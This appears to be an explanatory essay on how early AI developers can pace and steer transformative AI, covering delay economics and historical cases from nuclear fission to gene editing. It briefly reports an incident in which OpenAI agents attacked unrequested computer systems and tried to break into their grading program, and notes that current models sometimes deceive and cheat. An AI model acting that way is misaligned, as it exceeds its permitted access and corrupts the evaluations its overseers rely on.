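# Phasing in disruptive technology responsibly: how early developers can affect the pace and direction of transformative AI

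## What does phasing in a technology mean, and who can do it?

Phasing in a technology means introducing it in steps and choosing when each step comes, who gets access and on what terms. Governments do this with laws and licences. Early developers, who are among the first able to build a technology, can also do it because for a time hardly anyone else can supply it. Researchers who study technology have long asked how much early developers' choices matter, and the question is now a practical one for the companies that may build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

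### From invention to diffusion

A technology can work in a laboratory long before it changes much outside. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) divide the long chain of causes between a gain in AI capability and its effects on society into stages. Invention is the creation of new methods and capabilities, such as a better large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code). Innovation, in their usage, is turning a capability into a useful product. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads and organisations adapt.

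A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies the distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion to lawyers. The next version of a language model is an invention, and a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

Each stage has its own brakes. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, lists them with an example and a way to measure progress:

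| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Herding of researchers around the same ideas |
| Product development | AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
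| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

People can take up a new technology quickly but take longer to use it extensively. In the United States, 40% of employees reported using AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. Narayanan also cites a figure of 40%, for US adults who use generative AI, but estimates that it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both sets of figures predate the much stronger models of 2026.

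Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects far faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he also distinguishes between AI's capability and its diffusion. He told a summit in India in February 2026 that even if AI development froze, its economic impact could be much greater than it was, because companies were slow to put existing models to work (Outlook India, *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption*, 2026).

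Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has many chances to shape AI's benefits and risks, and can worry less about how fast capability grows, because those benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

The argument is weakest for developers' internal use of their own models, before any customer gets access. One such use is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, and those systems then do the same. In the limited form, people still direct the work. Claude models write more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the full form, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's AI cannot do this but may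 be able to in the near future.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026 mainly to this process. It also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but the agents caused it while working on a graded task, a stage that normally comes before any release.

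### Pace and direction

Pace is how quickly capability grows or a technology spreads. Direction is which capabilities and uses come first, with what safeguards and for whose benefit. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that research on "responsible innovation" treats the two as separate things to govern. They criticise European Union policy for treating innovation of any kind as good in itself, which leads officials to focus on how to follow the path already chosen and neglect the choice between paths.

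A developer can slow either the growth of AI capability or its diffusion without slowing the other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, distinguishes limits on computing power or automated research from longer waits before release. Limits on computing power or research slow the growth of capability, and AI companies now call this pacing. A company that holds back a finished model for six months while it trains the next one at full speed has slowed only diffusion. A developer can also change direction without changing pace, for instance by giving a model to people who repair software before releasing it to the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI companies now need to both steer and slow down.

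### What a developer decides

An AI developer has these decisions largely in its own hands, within the law:

- When to train. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next frontier model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Freedom Bunker puts the delay at six weeks or more.
- What to use a new model for inside the company. Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work.
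- When to release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, according to ChinaTalk, while Chinese developers seem to bring theirs out quickly.
- To whom. Google DeepMind tests a model internally, then lets in trusted outside testers, then makes a limited release and watches how people use it. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with the company's director of frontier safety and governance, sets out this sequence.
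- At what price. In 2025 most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies that used its models within their own products, Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). For such a developer, the price affects which products other firms can afford to build.
- What to publish. Other companies can adopt a published safety method, an effect Amodei counts on. They can also learn from a published training method and catch up sooner.

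Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. DeepMind can still add safeguards after launch because it does not release its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

AI companies' decisions directly affect invention and, through access and price, influence product development and early adoption. They have little effect on the last stage, because AI companies don't decide how soon hospitals reorganise their work or parliaments change the law.

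### The Collingridge dilemma

To use these decisions well, a developer would need to know what the technology will do, but nobody knows that early on. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and researchers now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and by the time those effects are clear, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the rising cost to groups with an interest in the technology's survival, which form around it and resist change.

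AI illustrates the first half. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge his predictions about the technology remarkably accurate and those about its social effects mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. They add that the harm some users suffer from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while a widely expected wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived by 2025.

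The dilemma is real, but it has exceptions. The law review article covers some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and identifies several kinds of risk that industrial democracies have managed well. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. For example, people can work out what a new engine's exhaust contains without long experience of the engine. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse in advance, but competent organisations run them, with several layers of protection and a shared habit of learning from failures. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are broad and loosely defined.

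Frontier AI has features of both groups. Its capabilities are about as broad and loosely defined as a technology's can be, yet only a few companies train the most capable models, much as a limited number of plants generate nuclear power. That concentration makes AI development easier for a supervisor to monitor. Collingridge would have liked it less, because he wanted society to keep its options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes it could correct. In Genus and Stirling's account, a system of many small units leaves more options than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

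Staged release is one response to the dilemma. Each step reveals some effects while the developer can still change or withdraw the system. This works only for effects that appear at small scale, and some, such as changes in the labour market, may not. Early choices also matter because their effects can last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the foundation of the internet as a case where early decisions about design and governance constrained what came later.

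Allan Dafoe, the DeepMind director, suspects that many claims of this kind are overstated. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a new technology only creates options, but military and economic competition forces societies to take them, because once one group gains an advantage from the technology, others must adopt it or lose out. Japan had limited its technological development for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years it was rebuilding itself to catch up. People also have limited control over timing. The ideas behind neural networks depended on cheap computing power, and once that was available somebody would probably have found them anyway. People can still influence how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first, according to the summary of *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. If that is right, an early developer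 should expect more influence over direction than over pace. The support for this view is a set of broad historical patterns, though, and these cannot settle how much a delay of months or a few years is worth.

### In what sense is a developer small?

Training frontier AI systems, the most capable in existence, now costs billions of dollars, but some frontier developers started small. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a handful of researchers. Amodei led work there on GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT was developed, and then left to found Anthropic with colleagues. Anthropic had no revenue in 2021. By July 2025 its annualized revenue was nearly $4.5 billion, though it was still losing money, according to Big Technology. Investors valued it at $1.5 trillion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the Russian magazine Profile reported in *Anthropic отложит подготовку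 новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

A company can be large by ordinary measures but small in its market, as a large farm is in the world wheat market. If the farm stops producing, others supply nearly the same thing. OpenAI in 2020 was closer to the reverse case, a minor business but one of very few organisations that trained language models on the scale of GPT-3. A developer's ability to phase in a technology depends on this second kind of size, which is determined by how many rivals it has and by its lead, the time a rival needs to reach the developer's current capability.

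### The frontier in December 2026

Three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest AI models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. Early in 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five US companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them.

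In his November 2026 essay, according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimated that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Independent figures for China fall in that range. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. But Epoch dates models by public release, and the frontier includes unreleased models, so ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two months to the American lead, based on its author's own estimate.

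Computing power alone would suggest a wider gap. The top US developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese counterparts, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers make up about six and a half of those months through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves a gap close to Epoch's figure of seven months. The match is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers may gain still more by following, for instance by buying training data months later at a fraction of the price.

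Opinion in Washington does not always match these measurements. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators kept saying China was about to catch up. Gaps between the US companies are shorter and harder for outsiders to measure, since any of them may have a stronger unreleased model.

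## When is a slower or differently ordered introduction better?

A lead of a few months lets a developer wait, but people go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Waiting can still be better if something useful happens during the delay. People may discover that the technology is dangerous while they can still turn back, a protective technology may arrive first, or researchers may make the technology itself safer.

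### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a technology yields benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but there is a 20% chance that adopting it causes an irreversible loss of 300. Society can adopt it now, wait a year and learn for certain whether it would cause the loss, or wait a year and learn nothing.

| Choice | Value if harmless (80%) | Value if harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
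| Adopt now | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 90 | −210 | 30 |

Delaying adoption by a year forgoes 10 in benefits, so the expected value falls from 40 to 30 if nobody learns anything in that time. It rises to 72 if society finds out during the year whether the technology is harmless, because society then adopts the technology only if it is.

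By the same arithmetic, it would be worth waiting up to five years to learn whether the technology is harmful. But if the chance of the loss were below about 5%, adopting at once would be better than waiting even one year. Even imperfect testing can justify a delay. A year of testing that never flags a harmless technology as harmful is worth the wait if it has at least a 24% chance of exposing a harmful one.

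Sometimes society can find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it. It could then use the technology at a tenth of full scale for the first year, which would reduce both the yield and the possible loss to a tenth. If that year is enough to show whether the technology is harmful, the plan is worth 67, nearly as much as finding out without any use. This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is untrue of a pathogen that can spread from a single laboratory.

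### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector in its model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely.

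A planner who wants the best result for society should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that the disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket gives the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output. ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies.

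Over time, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so every sector eventually switches, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Under reasonable conditions, adoption begins slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. The estimated chance of disaster then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

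Society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly for two reasons. The possible damage grows faster too, and most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. A higher growth rate can still speed up adoption at first, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, but later it slows adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler rule lets low-risk sectors choose freely and bars the others from using the technology until a set date.

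Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their inputs are, and the periods of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. People in the model also learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. This assumption matters for AI developers because the unexpected harm from flattering chatbots suggests that some learning requires use, which favours small trials over waiting. According to a summary in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee across many accounts of learning.

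Second, the new technology in the model keeps improving even if nobody uses it. The planner therefore slows the technology's spread without slowing its improvement, and a sector that waits gets a better product later. AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers and investors, so holding back one product could also slow development of the next.

### Changing the order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different approach, which he called differential technological development. He argued that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but they can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. In biotechnology, for instance, the approach would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

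Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, identify three kinds of technology worth bringing forward. Anders Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, explains the differences:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. Locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are an example.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the source of the risk. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which engineers are now developing before those computers can break today's codes, fits this description.
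- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for electricity from fossil fuels. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so early support made later adoption cheaper.

Developing protective technologies sooner has a practical advantage over delaying risky ones, because it needs only one willing developer or funder. If ten laboratories can each release a risky technology, all ten must refrain, and the chance that one of them misjudges the risk rises with their number. An organisation that cannot slow its rivals can still change the order in which technologies arrive. The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* concludes that this approach can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

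The method requires telling protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. In the 1960s, Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks effects are easier to predict when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

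Protections also cannot always come first, because building them sometimes requires the risky technology. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) early because it could help defend against other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology. Sandberg reports that AI safety researchers still debate this argument. They agree more widely that methods for keeping powerful AI safe should arrive before powerful AI.

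### Time for safety research

Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when many researchers and public figures called for a pause, because there was little to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI in those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models sometimes deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can examine why and test remedies. In the essay that sets out his three-step proposal for pacing, he estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

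This explains why alignment researchers can do more with a year now than they could in 2023, but it applies less to other uses of time. Amodei also wants pacing to give the public longer to decide how society should use AI, and legislators could have started working on that question without stronger models.

In the worked example, a year's delay for safety research that reveals nothing about the danger is justified only if the research cuts the chance of the loss from 20% to below about 17%. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so it is unknown whether a real year of research would do that much.

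Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how much depends on this. In his model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard rate, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, h is the danger of operating a model that capable, and k is the danger of each further gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

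Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually every mental task in 18 months, with a 75% chance of losing control of it in that period. Gan then has the laboratory spend a year on safety research alone before it resumes development at the original speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development at that speed takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's main case. Customers get no service for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

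These results are weak evidence about the real effect of a delay, because much of the benefit of waiting is assumed in the inputs. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the group's separate judgement that a system of independent risk assessment and government limits would cut the risk to about 40%, and he treats that system as a 12-month pause. The 75% figure is also high compared with the surveys Gan cites, in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%.

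The model is more useful for showing what a delay requires. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main case, keeping the hazard rate below Gan's limit (about 1.6% a month for each of three companies) requires delaying development by more than a year. During a delay, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate if the laboratory stops research and uses all its computing power to serve customers, but at about 2.7 times the usual rate if it puts everything into safety research.

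### Lives and benefits lost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and could die either from the operation or from waiting.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase expected lifespan if the chance x that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 must exceed 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

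Neither threshold shows that society should hurry, because waiting a few years is different from never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety progress, it is often best to launch at once if the initial risk is low and to wait a few years if it is higher. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves.

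Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects safety research to speed up once a system is ready for full use, because researchers can then test the system itself. The largest gains might come within weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Like Amodei, he thinks a pause is more useful when researchers have the right systems to study. But the burst of progress is an assumption, and the plan works only if the developer can contain the system safely while studying it. A model can cause trouble before deployment, as the incident with OpenAI's agents showed.

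A badly timed or designed pause could also do harm. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Work may move to less careful developers. Computing power and methods may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends. In Gan's model, the same growth in computing power helps, because the laboratory returns to its old speed and spends the surplus on safety. A laboratory that used the surplus to catch up would create the jump that Bostrom fears.

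Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only the interests of people alive today. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. His earlier work found that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be right in theory when they reduce the risk of extinction. Some people alive today also disagree with the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

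### Risk from existing capability and from new steps

Delay can be dangerous even if we care mainly about the long-term survival of civilisation. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. In Gan's formula, h represents state risk and k represents transition risk.

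State risk accumulates with time. If a certain level of technology carries some risk of catastrophe each year, a society that passes through it in five years instead of ten faces about half the risk at that level. If the society stays there forever, catastrophe is eventually inevitable. Technological progress can also protect people, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so the risk may rise for a time and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that faster growth usually improves the odds of survival. In one of their illustrations, the yearly risk is 0.1% and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

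Slower progress does not, by contrast, necessarily reduce transition risk. If every new invention carries a fixed risk, like a turn at Russian roulette, slowing down spreads the same total risk over more years, while stopping altogether avoids the risk from later inventions. Slowing down reduces the total only if rushing makes each step more dangerous, or if people use the extra time to make each step safer. Amodei expects both with AI because he fears that recursive self-improvement could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

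Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their conclusion to cases where all technologies speed up together, which leaves open whether to delay one dangerous technology while vaccines and other protections advance. Their conclusion also depends on reasonably good safety policy, and they say it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This finding weakens the case for stopping technological progress in general much more than the case for briefly delaying one kind of AI.

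How long to wait depends on whether safety improves faster than other risks accumulate. In Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal. Suppose launching now has an 80% chance of success. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for that person only if it raises the chance of success to about 82%. For civilisation as a whole, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration uses a yearly risk of 0.1%, so an increase to 80.1% would be enough. People can therefore agree on every fact about AI safety and still disagree about a delay, because they disagree about whose survival counts. Both figures assume that the whole world waits, and a single developer's delay reduces risk less if its rivals carry on.

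## What did early developers of earlier technologies achieve?

Scientists and companies have tried several times to hold back a technology that their rivals could also develop. Five of these attempts, from nuclear fission in 1939 to mirror life today, have had very different results.

### Nuclear fission

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger,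 while Szilard wanted to prepare for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear physics group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, describing his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, but the group thought laboratories everywhere were pursuing this result.

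The Columbia physicists had meanwhile asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their own papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to support it, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

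Joliot refused about a week later. He believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. If others published first, the group might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A misleading press release also suggested that an American laboratory had already announced the main result. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history published in 1945, attributes the refusal to one letter published in an American journal. Weart's account, which draws on the cables and on interviews, makes a single cause unlikely.

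Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt, in which the government played no part, worked better. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The finding meant that a reactor could use carbon to slow neutrons, which helps sustain a chain reaction. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before publication, and a committee of scientists decided which ones to withhold.

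German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also had drawbacks, as British researchers dismissed carbon too, and Soviet physicists guessed that an American project existed when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

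### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a course she attended, warned that the altered bacteria might spread cancer. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg postponed related work.

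Other researchers carried on. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) copied recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, in bacteria. Berg's student John Morrow then worked with them to copy frog DNA, without Berg's knowledge. Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Morrow chose frog DNA because it was much less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg's restraint therefore did little to slow the field and lost his laboratory the credit for being first, but the worry behind it influenced which animal genes researchers copied first.

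In July 1974 Berg tried again, this time with ten other scientists. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, for instance in bacteria

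The signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, acknowledged that the danger was only potential and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The pause gave scientists time to agree on rules. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed to resume work under strict conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched precautions to risk. The most dangerous permitted experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. Some also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million could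 survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the subject, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

Commercial interest grew during the same period. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, four months after the two signed the letter. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 and joined a race to copy the gene for human insulin. In early 1977, a UCSF laboratory in the same race used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists kept working with the results for a time after they discovered the breach, and the university investigated only when rumours spread. Genentech legally avoided the strictest guidelines, which covered natural DNA, by building the insulin gene from chemicals.

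The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) report that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995, and that millions had been done without known harm. The feared dangers were small, so the moratorium probably prevented little or no harm. Its clearest achievement was political. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) credits the scientists' openness with winning public trust and avoiding restrictive national laws.

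### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already a successful product when scientists discovered that they were dangerous. The chemical company DuPont and the carmaker General Motors introduced them around 1930 as safe coolants for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

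A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1975 DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer, but it also opposed regulation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. The substitutes would cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

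In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits the next year and estimated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century and restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

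In early March 1988, three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise, but the company still refused to stop producing CFCs. Later that month, a large scientific review found that ozone was declining over populated regions too, and DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out. CFCs brought in about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the substitutes. In 1990, the treaty's members agreed to end almost all CFC production.

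DuPont's decision helped, but it came 14 years after the first warning and six months after governments had agreed to act. If DuPont had stopped alone in 1975, competitors could have taken many of its customers. It influenced governments earlier by telling them about substitutes, because they could accept strict limits more easily once they knew that industry could meet them. Many of the first substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce the most widely used group of them as well.

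### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all later generations. By 2015 a cheap gene-editing method called CRISPR had made such changes feasible, and scientists, including some veterans of Asilomar, called for restraint. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on the call, describes how they presented their effort as a continuation of Asilomar. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that using edited embryos to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They supported laboratory research under suitable rules.

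The agreement held for less than three years. In November 2018, after a journalist uncovered his work, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not stopped him. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR and many clinics could implant embryos, so the agreement depended on the restraint of a great many people.

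According to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), 70 countries now prohibit heritable gene editing as too dangerous. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for it. Patent holders can also set conditions when they license gene-editing tools. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease usually have an alternative, because clinics can test several embryos and implant one without it.

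Commercial pressure has still grown. Three start-ups were considering embryo editing in 2025, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that one of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, but that its co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The technology is improving too. Two studies in 2026 edited embryos with a more precise method that changes one letter of DNA at a time, though Hunt's sources still see significant obstacles to safe use. In 2015, safety was the reason scientists could most easily agree on, but each technical advance weakens it, so people who object to choosing children's traits will need other arguments.

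### Mirror life

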